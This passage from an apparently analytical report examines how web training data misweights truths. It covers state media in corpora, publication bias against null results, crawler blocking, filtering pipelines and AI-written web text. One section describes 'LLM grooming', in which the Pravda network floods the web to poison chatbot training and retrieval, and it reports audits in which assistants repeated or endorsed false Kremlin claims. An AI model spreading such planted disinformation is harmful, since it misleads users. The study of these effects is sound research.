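Governments can arrange for many outlets to publish the same text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long stretches of wording with one of these collections, 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

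Only 12 percent of the matching documents were on known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, where a reader could easily mistake them for independent sources. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched by web address instead of wording and found that state media made up 0.2 percent of Chinese pages. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, but the gap between their results is about what one would expect if most copies are on sites not listed as state media.

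State-coordinated text isn't necessarily false. A scripted report that a party congress opened on Tuesday is probably accurate, and such reports may mislead mainly through what they leave out. There is some evidence that this text affects models. Nine raters compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about Chinese politics, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 percent of the time. Waight and colleagues also gave a small model extra training on scripted articles, which made its answers more favourable. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction, so scripts are unlikely to explain the whole gap between languages.

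Li and colleagues found that state media's share of pages in a large English web corpus fell from 0.36 percent in 2013 to 0.19 percent in 2025. Within that share, however, outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 to 93 percent, partly because independent public broadcasters began to block crawlers. The 39 and 93 percent figures apply 2025 judgements about who controls each outlet to every year. With the 2022 judgements, the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.

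State media supply a much larger share of pages in languages with little text. They account for 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the corpus and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones, and in both languages nearly 60 percent of the state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 6.8 percent of pages in Māori and 6.4 percent in Scottish Gaelic, but all of these come from independent public broadcasters, so a large share does not always indicate propaganda.

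A government can also create a majority by silencing the other side. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, argues that on topics where Russian law punishes dissent, the one-sidedness of Russian-language text reflects the law rather than a consensus. Even if millions of people wrote about such a topic without copying one another, their agreement would be poor evidence, because those who disagree have good reason not to publish.

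### Networks that flood the web

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper, consists of at least 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Researchers suspect that the network is aimed at chatbots and the crawlers that collect their training text, a tactic known as LLM grooming. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of their answers to relevant questions.

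*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that the Common Crawl archive contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. But a single monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, 50,000 times as many.

DFRLab also tested what one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, had memorised. Given the opening sentence of a false article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most of the Pravda network's pages are too recent for this model to have seen, so DFRLab's warning that they will skew future models is a prediction. Reciting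 an article also doesn't show that the model would endorse its claims when somebody asks a question.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure than NewsGuard. They put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Nearly all the Pravda citations they found were in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. They attribute the citations to these gaps, known as data voids, rather than to manipulation. But the two explanations overlap, because a network that publishes on everything will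 be the only source on topics nobody else has covered.

GDI's tests show how much the results depend on the questions. Its researchers asked only about data voids, which few people ask about, and found high rates of repetition. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the contested claim in about 70 percent of their answers. Many of those answers attributed the claim or cast doubt on it, but Claude presented it as true in about a fifth of all its answers and Mistral in about a third.

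The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), is a report from a NATO-accredited research centre. It analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave to ordinary election questions during Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources that the researchers classed as owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations. Most of the others were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they were most common on well-documented topics, a pattern that data voids can't explain. The answers were mostly factual but rarely mentioned that a source belonged to a state.

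These audits tested assistants that search the web as they answer, so they provide little evidence of what the models learned in training. Even so, the covert network mattered far less than outlets that have published under their own names for years.

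## Missing negative results in the scientific record

Science comes closest to having a complete list of what people left off the web, because some funders and regulators record studies before anyone knows the results. Researchers can compare those records with the studies that were published. They find publication bias, which means that a study's result affects its chance of publication. Null results, in which an expected effect did not appear, are the most likely to go missing.

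### Results that nobody wrote up

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced 221 survey experiments conducted through TESS from 2002 to 2012. TESS is a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs researchers' experiments on representative samples of American adults. Reviewers had approved each design, and TESS required enough participants to detect the expected effect, so poor quality is unlikely to explain why a study stayed unpublished.

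Roughly 60 percent of the experiments with strong results appeared in print, as did about half of those with mixed results, but only 20 percent of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the null results, so most of the loss happened before any editor was involved. More than half of the null results they did write up appeared in print, and among written-up experiments, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published.

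Journals may still be partly responsible. When 26 of the researchers explained by email why they had not written up a null result, 15 said they saw no chance of publishing one, even if they found it interesting. They may have learned that from earlier rejections, and the null results that people did submit may have been the most publishable ones. Nine others had turned to other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples, and left the better experiments that had failed unpublished.

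*The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025) followed later TESS projects and found that researchers still tended not to write up statistically insignificant results, though much less than in the previous decade.

Medicine has a record of trials separate from the journals, because drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about their trials. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 appeared in journals as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, three appeared as negative and five were reframed as positive.

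When journals reject a paper, a crawler may still find a draft of it online. But if nobody wrote up a result, it is missing from web text.

### Accepting papers before the results are known

Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which researchers submit their question and methods for review before they collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

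Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 psychology Registered Reports and in a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96 percent of the standard papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* cites earlier counts with figures similar to the one for standard papers: 97 percent for articles in four journals in 1959, and over 92 percent for psychology and psychiatry papers in 2010.

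Publication bias may not explain the whole 52-point difference. *Registered Reports*, an early paper arguing for the format, recommended it as a partial remedy for the lack of incentives to replicate studies and report negative results, so the format may attract researchers who already doubt an effect. Researchers writing standard papers can also try several analyses and report the one that worked, which turns some null results into false positives instead of hiding them. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the difference. In 2019 Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz found a smaller difference in psychology, 64 percent for preregistered papers against 79 percent for others, but most preregistered papers come with no promise of publication.

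Honest and complete reporting could hardly produce a literature in which 96 percent of results are positive. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and researchers often aim for 80 percent. Even if every hypothesis in psychology were true and every study had that power, only 80 percent of results would be positive.

Publication bias is much harder to measure without a list of unpublished studies or a format like this one. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) simulated statistical tests that look for signs of missing results in published papers. When the true effects varied from study to study and the data did not fit a test's assumptions, the tests often missed the bias even with 1,000 studies. A language model trained on the same papers has no more evidence of the missing results than these tests do.

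### A hundred hypotheses

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses once each, and 30 are true. A test gives a positive result 80 percent of the time when the hypothesis is true and 5 percent of the time when it is false. Journals publish every positive result and one in ten null results.

| Hypotheses | Positive results | Null results | Published nulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 true | 24 | 6 | 0.6 |
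| 70 false | 3.5 | 66.5 | 6.65 |
| All 100 | 27.5 | 72.5 | 7.25 |

Of every 100 tests, 27.5 are positive. The journals publish all of these but only 7.25 null results, so about 79 percent of published results are positive.

Most of these papers are still right. Of the 27.5 positive results, 24 (87 percent) concern true hypotheses. Including the published nulls, 88 percent of published results are correct, compared with 90.5 percent of all results. Selection barely changes the share of papers that are correct, but it nearly triples the apparent success rate, so anyone who used the journals to estimate how often a new idea works would guess far too high. In this report's terms, the success rate of hypotheses is a misweighted truth, and about 60 correct null results are missing altogether.

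The one-in-ten rate is close to the rate in the antidepressant trials. Among the TESS experiments, null results were published about a third as often as strong ones. At the TESS rate, about 53 percent of published results in the example would be positive, still nearly twice the real share.

The 87 percent figure depends on a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If researchers try enough different analyses to raise that rate to 25 percent, the number of false positives rises from 3.5 to 17.5, and only 58 percent of the positive results concern true hypotheses.

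### How false claims harden into facts

Selective publication can do more damage when scientists test a claim more than once, as they usually do with important claims. Nissen and colleagues modelled a community that updates its belief in a claim after each published test. The community accepts the claim as fact if its belief rises above one threshold, rejects it if belief falls below another, and stops testing in either case. It knows the tests' error rates and updates correctly, except that it doesn't account for unpublished negative results.

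With the error rates from the example, a positive result is 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the odds on the claim by 16. A null result is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false, so it divides the odds by 4.75. A positive result therefore raises the natural log of the odds by 2.77, and a null result lowers it by 1.56.

Now let r be the share of nulls that journals publish, and suppose that the claim is false. The average movement per experiment is

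0.05 × 2.77 − 0.95 × r × 1.56

This is zero when r, the share of null results that journals publish, is about 0.09. Below that, the literature on a false claim makes the claim look more and more likely to be true, even though nearly every experiment gives a null result.

When r is 0.1, the two terms almost cancel and the outcome depends mostly on chance. If the community starts at even odds, accepts a claim at 90 percent belief and drops it at 10 percent, a false claim has about a 49 percent chance of acceptance, compared with about 5 percent if journals publish every null result. Of the hundred hypotheses above, the community would accept about 34 false ones and nearly all of the 30 true ones. If it started at 30 percent belief, which matches the share of those hypotheses that are true, it would accept about 16 false ones.

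Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't always help. If published results favor the wrong answer on average, reading more of them makes reaching that answer more likely. In a model with a false-positive rate of 25 percent, Nissen and colleagues found that stricter evidence thresholds increased the acceptance of false claims when journals published less than about 30 percent of negative results. True claims are at little risk of being rejected in almost every version of the model, because missing negative results can only make them look better supported.

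Some of this may correct itself, because a null result becomes more interesting once a claim is widely believed. The first papers on whether animals with more symmetrical bodies attract more mates all reported strong associations. Later papers increasingly reported none, probably because journal editors had begun to find null results newsworthy. In a model by Nissen and colleagues, scientists accepted far fewer false claims, though still some, when null results became easier to publish as belief in a claim grew.

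The model is a warning about what could happen, not an estimate of how many textbook facts are false. Real readers are less careful with statistics than the model's readers, but many do suspect that null results are missing. For web text, what happens after a false claim is accepted matters as much as how often such claims are accepted. Textbooks and reviews repeat the claim as fact without mentioning the alternatives, and researchers stop testing it, so the truth is likely to be outnumbered as well as hard to find.

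### Null hypotheses from language models

Scientists sometimes predict that there will be no effect. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how often people and language models make such predictions. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract each paper's background, scientific puzzle and hypotheses. They then gave 26 models only the background and the puzzle, and each model proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had.

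Bao and colleagues counted only what they call substantive nulls, in which the researcher predicts that there will be no effect. One team, for example, predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party. GPT-4o, given the same question, predicted that more opposing content would make people feel warmer toward that party. Bao and colleagues excluded the routine hypothesis that "there is no difference between the groups", which researchers write down only in order to reject it.

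Researchers proposed a substantive null in 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so far less often. In a random sample of 10,000 papers, the rate was 1.03 percent for researchers, 0.06 percent for GPT-4.1 and 0.01 percent for o1. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of any model shown, at 0.33 percent. In 90.6 percent of the papers where researchers had proposed a null, none of the 26 models did. Giving the models the paper's introduction did not close the gap, and neither did letting one of them search the web. The gap was about as large for journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint, which the models had almost certainly not seen in training.

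Bao and colleagues discuss three possible causes. Published papers contain few null results, so the models had few examples to learn from. Models also compress their training text, which may weaken rare patterns further. Post-training may also be responsible, because it rewards answers people like, and people may prefer a promising idea to a discouraging one.

To test the last explanation, they compared three models before and after post-training. Qwen3-4B proposed 71 percent fewer nulls afterwards and Ministral-3B proposed 91 percent fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3 percent more. They conclude that there is no consistent pattern. That is fair for three small models, but in two of them post-training removed most of the nulls that pretraining had left, so the scientific record cannot be the only cause.

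The prompt may also have contributed to the gap. It asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", so a model that had learned how hard null results are to publish would be following instructions by leaving out hypotheses that predict them. Models also tend to give typical answers, so a hypothesis that people propose once in a hundred papers would appear even less often in a model's output, whether or not it predicted a null result. The authors had an advantage, since some of them had probably seen early results before they settled on a hypothesis. The gap is real for these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, but it is weak evidence about how much harm publication bias did.

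In the same project, scientists judged the models' ideas by rating five hypotheses based on their own papers, which produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Of the qualities they rated, how likely they thought an idea was to be true best predicted their willingness to pursue it, well ahead of novelty and feasibility. Models that rated the hypotheses agreed only weakly with the scientists, scored almost all of them as fairly good, and rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors'. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36. A laboratory that used such a model to pick its projects would add an unreliable filter to the existing ones.

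Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. About a quarter contained a statement that something had no effect or made no difference. That share had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Having a model polish 100,000 older abstracts did not change how many contained such statements, so polishing alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Researchers may be taking more ideas from models, or working more with large datasets in which even tiny effects are statistically significant. The timing cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out causes unrelated to AI.

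### Chauhan's gap and index

*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) tries to measure the problem, with two measures, for AI systems that read papers, propose hypotheses and evaluate the results. The null result gap is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or that replicate. The amplification index multiplies together the biases that a system adds when it retrieves papers, writes about them and judges what it has written.

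| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology studies that replicated | 36% | Measured in 100 studies |
| Psychology hypotheses presented as successful | 92% | Taken as given, though close to the 2010 count |
| Gap in psychology | 0.56 | The second figure minus the first |
| Gap in drug discovery | 0.60 | Rough estimate, partly from a team that reproduced 11 of 53 landmark studies |
| Gap in cancer biology | 0.35 | Rough estimate from a replication project |
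| Multipliers for retrieving, writing and judging | 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 | Assumed |
| Amplification index | 2.18 | Product of the three assumptions |

The gap in psychology combines figures from different sets of papers, and a failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. A deeper problem is that, despite its name, the gap does not count missing null results. Both of its terms describe only published hypotheses, so it mostly measures false positives among published papers. In the example of the hundred hypotheses, 65 of the 72.5 null results are unpublished, but the gap is only 0.08, because about 79 percent of published results are positive and 71 percent of published hypotheses are true.

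Chauhan calls the multipliers first-order estimates and says that nobody has measured them in a working system. The 1.4 for retrieval rests partly on Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published. Chauhan acknowledges that this is not the same as a multiplier of 1.4, and the finding concerns publication, which comes before retrieval. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, which excludes any system that corrects the bias, for instance by searching for failed replications. Chauhan argues that the exact numbers don't matter because even 1.1 at each stage gives an index of 1.33, but any three multipliers above 1 would give an index above 1.

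The paper also uses "index" for both the product of the multipliers (2.18) and that product times the gap (1.22). Chauhan says neither is a probability, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, so it is unclear what 1.22 measures.

The worry is reasonable, and some of the studies that Chauhan cites support it better than the index does. In one, ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 reports on the quality of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other known problems, and none of the reports mentioned the retractions or problems. The model either lacked this information or failed to use it.

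### Publishing the failures

Chauhan proposes databases of null results that AI systems could search. Each entry would give the hypothesis, the method, the outcome, the effect size with its margin of error, and a link to any plan the researchers registered in advance. Journals would also require papers produced with AI to say what share of the claims in the system's sources were null or had failed to replicate. Readers couldn't tell from that share how many null results were missing, but they could see whether the system had access to any.

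*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) argues that it once made some sense for researchers to leave failed experiments unpublished. Few people would have read the reports when finding one took longer than repeating the experiment. A language model can now search them in seconds.

Lee does not want researchers to publish everything that went wrong. A sound experiment that found no effect is evidence about the world, while a badly designed one is evidence about method, and often nobody can tell which it was. Training a model on a mix of the two could make it worse. If a database recorded "no effect" for a drug tested on six people, a model might learn that a useful drug does nothing.

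There is some evidence that language models can learn from records of failures. Lee cites a 2025 study by Alessandra Toniato and colleagues in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training improved its predictions of reaction outcomes. Chemistry is a favourable case, because a reaction has a standard description and a fairly clear result. Lee proposes a broader test in which models would predict the outcomes of several hundred finished clinical trials, with and without records of related failures. The test would also show whether models expect too many trials to succeed. Lee had not run the test, and describes the paper as a conceptual framework without empirical validation.

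Franco and colleagues found that researchers lose interest in a null result before they write anything, and neither proposal solves that problem. Making databases easy to search does not give researchers a reason to fill them in. Franco and colleagues suggest creating prestigious outlets for null results, or having funders penalize researchers who never report on the work they were paid to do. Registered Reports avoid part of the problem because researchers have already written half the paper, and have a journal waiting for the rest, when they get a null result.

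## What crawlers, quality filters and AI-written text remove

Suppose the gardener does write up her eggshell trial and post it on a forum. Developers still train models on only a small part of the web, which they have collected, sorted and reweighted. Most of what they discard is junk, but some of it is true and appears nowhere else. A growing share of what they keep is text that earlier models generated.

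### Pages that vanish and sites that turn crawlers away

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) found that a quarter of sampled web pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were gone by October 2023, including 38 percent of those from 2013. The sites they were on usually still worked. The sample came from Common Crawl, which had saved a copy of each page, so developers can still train on the lost ones. Truths are more at risk on pages that vanished before any crawler reached them, and a sample from an archive can't show how many of those there were.

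Stefan Baack, who studied Common Crawl in 2024, found that it prioritizes sites that many others link to, so it may take a long time to reach a small forum. This may also be one reason its archive holds so little of the web's Hindi text. Paywalls, like logins, keep most crawlers out.

Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and crawlers obey it voluntarily. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 sites behind three open corpora. The share of the corpora's text that came from sites fully barring at least one major AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to 5 to 7 percent in April 2024. Among the largest sites the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and for large news sites it reached nearly 45 percent. These figures overstate what Common Crawl stood to lose, because a site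 counts as restricted even if it bars only OpenAI. On the largest sites in one corpus, rules against OpenAI covered 25.9 percent of the text and rules against Common Crawl 13.3 percent.

Restrictions have since spread fastest among reliable publishers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23 percent in September 2023. The sample had 6.4 reputable sites for every misinformation site. If each site that barred one crawler had barred them all, and all the crawlers had obeyed, 2.8 reputable sites would have remained open for every open misinformation site. That is an upper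 limit on the change in the ratio, which counts sites rather than pages.

Outside the news, blocking is much less common. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a study that found OpenAI's main crawler fully blocked on 10.6 percent of the top million sites, and notes that some owners only chose a web platform or switched on a setting. But news publishers have gone further this year. Reuters and Time now block every AI bot they have not approved (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). The Wall Street Journal also disallows bots by default (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). In June, American publishers told Common Crawl to stop collecting their pages and delete its archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

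*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that obeying robots.txt rules removed only 8 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of educational pages. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and health. Some of their text survived in copies on other sites, and other outlets will have reported many of the same facts, so the main loss is probably exclusive reporting and detail. Current rules can also remove old text. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to everything in their corpus since 2013, so a publisher that had only recently blocked crawlers could remove a decade of articles.

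### From 252.6 billion documents to 3.15 billion

Few developers say how they process the pages they collect, but *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model, gives a count for nearly every step.

| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules and a filter for English | 38.8 billion |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
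| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selecting by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

Only one document in 80 reached the main training run. Many of the others were repeat copies of pages that an earlier crawl had already saved, so the share of distinct pages lost is much smaller.

The simple rules drop pages that come from blocked sites, contain too many symbols or stock spam phrases, or are very short or very long. They remove a lot of spam, but they can also drop an accurate two-line reply on a gardening forum because it is too short.

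Language filters can remove text by people who mix languages. *PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a corpus that leaves out any document with less than 70 percent of its words in Pashto script. This removes mislabelled pages, along with pages whose writers switch between Pashto and another language. A farmer who describes a crop disease half in Pashto and half in English could fail both this filter and an English one.

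### One copy instead of a thousand

Removing duplicates is the step that most clearly helps outnumbered truths. If 2,000 sites carry the same page of garden tips word for word and one site carries the gardener's report, this step reduces the 2,000 copies of the myth to one, alongside the one report. It also removes repeated copies of a scripted newspaper article or a press release. Developers do this mainly because repeated text wastes training time and encourages models to memorise it.

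The correction is only partial, because the software compares wording. If a hundred bloggers each reword the eggshell tip, their posts still count as a hundred documents, even if they all got it from the same place. The Olmo 3 team kept the most recent page in each group of near copies. This favours pages whose owners have corrected a mistake, but it also loses any detail an owner has cut.

Duplicates also build up when developers combine corpora, since many corpora draw on the same archive. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed 11.6 percent of its tokens as duplicates, mostly text that several corpora had taken from Common Crawl.

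Some developers then put part of the repetition back, on the theory that people copy good pages more often. *K2-V2* (2025) gives documents with two to five copies a weight of 3, rising in steps to 10 for those with more than 1,000. Under that rule the garden tips would outweigh the gardener's report by ten to one, compared with 2,000 to one if every copy were kept and equal weight if all duplicates were removed. Web documents with at least two copies make up about 37 percent of K2-V2's training mix, and those with only one make up 20 percent. The Olmo 3 team discarded the copy counts and instead repeated the documents with the highest quality scores, up to seven times.

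### What a quality score measures

A quality classifier is a small program that learns to tell good text from ordinary web text by example. Developers give it a set of documents they consider good and a random sample of the web. It assigns a weight to each word or short phrase, positive if the phrase is more typical of the good set and negative if it is more typical of the random one. For a new document, it adds up the weights of the phrases it finds and turns the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1:

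score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

This procedure doesn't check whether claims are true, so a false sentence in the style of an encyclopedia gets a similar score to a true one.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. When they scored articles from American high school newspapers, larger schools and schools in urban, educated and wealthy areas got higher scores on average. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values, for instance, went with a rise of one percentage point in the score, and all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

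Style and subject mattered more. Among student opinion pieces, doubling the length added about 9 points to the score, while using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. An article entirely about Donald Trump and the election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, the gardener's report about lettuces is at a disadvantage because of its short length, first-person style and subject.

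Gururangan and colleagues also scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated high or low for factual reliability, and found no significant difference in scores between the two groups. The test is a little crude because unreliable outlets also print plenty of accurate articles, and it covers only news. A filter that can't distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones may still make a corpus more truthful by removing fake shops and pages of scrambled keywords. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) supports this view. It reports that such filters help by discarding poor text, and that the text they keep doesn't much resemble the examples of good text.

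Developers have since changed their examples. Olmo 3's classifier learned from plain-language explanations on Reddit and from three collections of questions, instructions and chats, much of it written by chatbots. "Quality" there means something close to "reads like a helpful answer". That may favour clear explanations by people who don't write like journalists, but it may also favour web pages written by chatbots. The Olmo 3 paper tests for neither effect. Checking facts is still uncommon at this stage. *CORTEX* (2026), which compares several methods of building a corpus, lists no assessment of factual accuracy for C4 or for DCLM, whose method Olmo 3 largely follows.

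### Safety filters, mixing and rewriting

Safety filters use classifiers or lists of banned words to find pornography, hate speech and other harmful text. Both methods remove some accurate writing about unpleasant subjects. A word list can't easily distinguish abuse from a victim's account of it, and Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such lists disproportionately exclude text by and about minorities. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) measured how many mentions of named entities, such as people and places, each method removed. One word list removed 1 to 4.2 percent, while methods that compare whole documents removed 11.2 to 44.6 percent. Quality filters left most of the toxic text in place, so developers can't rely on one kind of filter for both jobs.

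Developers remove some text deliberately and for good reason. The Olmo 3 team removed academic-style PDFs that turned out to be bank statements or similar private papers, though their contents may be true. The MobileLLM-R2 team removed 2.3 million documents that shared a run of 13 words or tokens with a test question, because a model that has seen the answers can't be tested fairly.

Next, developers decide how much of each subject to include. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to predict which mixture would score best. That mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. It also included 805 billion tokens from scientific PDFs, about 14 percent of the total, which restored some material that had been left out because it wasn't popular, such as sound papers that no blog ever mentioned. But which subjects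 gain depends on the tests, and Olmo 3's emphasized science, medicine, mathematics and code. No benchmark covers where water collects in a particular valley, so this method gives developers no reason to include more text about it.

After the main training run, the Olmo 3 team ran a shorter phase on 100 billion tokens, about 58 percent of them labeled "synthetic". Many of these are existing pages that a model has rewritten in another format, such as Reddit threads turned into flashcards. Rewriting could keep a rare truth from being lost by stating it in several ways. But each retelling can also lose detail, and a flashcard is too short to hold a thread in which five gardeners disagree. The paper reports how such data changed test scores, which would not show whether the rewritten text kept the disagreement.

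### How much of the web AI now writes

By the newest and most careful estimate, about 24 percent of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that AI had written or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots since 2019. It ran a detector called Open Pangram on every page, and also ran a different kind of detector on pages containing English.

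Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the answer. Let θ be the true share of AI pages, h the share of those that the detector catches, and m the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags, f, is then hθ + m(1 − θ), which gives

θ = (f − m) / (h − m)

Open Pangram wrongly flagged about 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022, when almost no web text came from AI. It caught about 72.5 percent of the English AI text in test collections. If it flagged 20 percent of pages, the true share of AI-written pages would be (0.20 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or about 23 percent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation that lets the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. Their 95 percent interval runs from 22.9 to 24.4 percent.

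The uncertainty is larger than that interval. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI in 10 percent of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8 percent for English pages, although both teams used the same detector and archive. Pew did not correct for errors. Applying the correction above with Pew's false-positive rate of about 1 percent would raise its figure only to about 13 percent. The remaining gap probably comes from choices such as how high a score counts as AI and which text to score. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and ignored very short pages, while Pew scored all the text in the body of each page.

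The studies' estimates are closer for recent pages. The Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though it notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports about 35 percent for sites newly published by mid-2025, using the Internet Archive and a different version of the detector.

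AI text is most common where first-hand reports from ordinary people are likely to be. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 27.5 percent of pages from the least-linked sites, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages, compared with 11.6 percent for the most central sites and about 6 percent for American government and university domains. Some of this is surely people using AI to help write down what they know, which adds truths to the web. Neither the detectors nor the estimates distinguish a farmer's notes polished with AI from a farming page that no farmer contributed to.

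Dolezal and colleagues tested whether AI text was making the web less accurate. Across 33 monthly samples, they found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors. However, AI pages were about 33 percent more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were, and far more cheerful in tone. With only 33 months of data, the test could have missed a small change in accuracy. It also could not detect missing truths, because a web on which everyone repeats the same correct statements has very few errors.

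### Models retelling text

AI-written pages are often retellings of other pages, like the human retellings that Bartlett studied. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts along chains of 50 steps. They used six models and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

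To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its starting value:

final = a + b × start

If b is between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the result back in leads to a / (1 − b), wherever the chain began. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.2, every chain heads for 0.5. The closer b is to zero, the less the original text matters. Perez and colleagues found such a point for every combination of model, instruction and property. Among the properties, the pull was strongest for toxicity, which usually fell to almost nothing within a few steps. Among the instructions, it was strongest for continuing the text and weakest for rephrasing it.

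They did not check whether any facts survived. But the effect of the instruction matters for the web, because "write me a post about slugs" leaves a model much more freedom than "rephrase my notes". Even close retelling can drop hedges early, as the library article that Gemini relayed showed.

### Models trained on models

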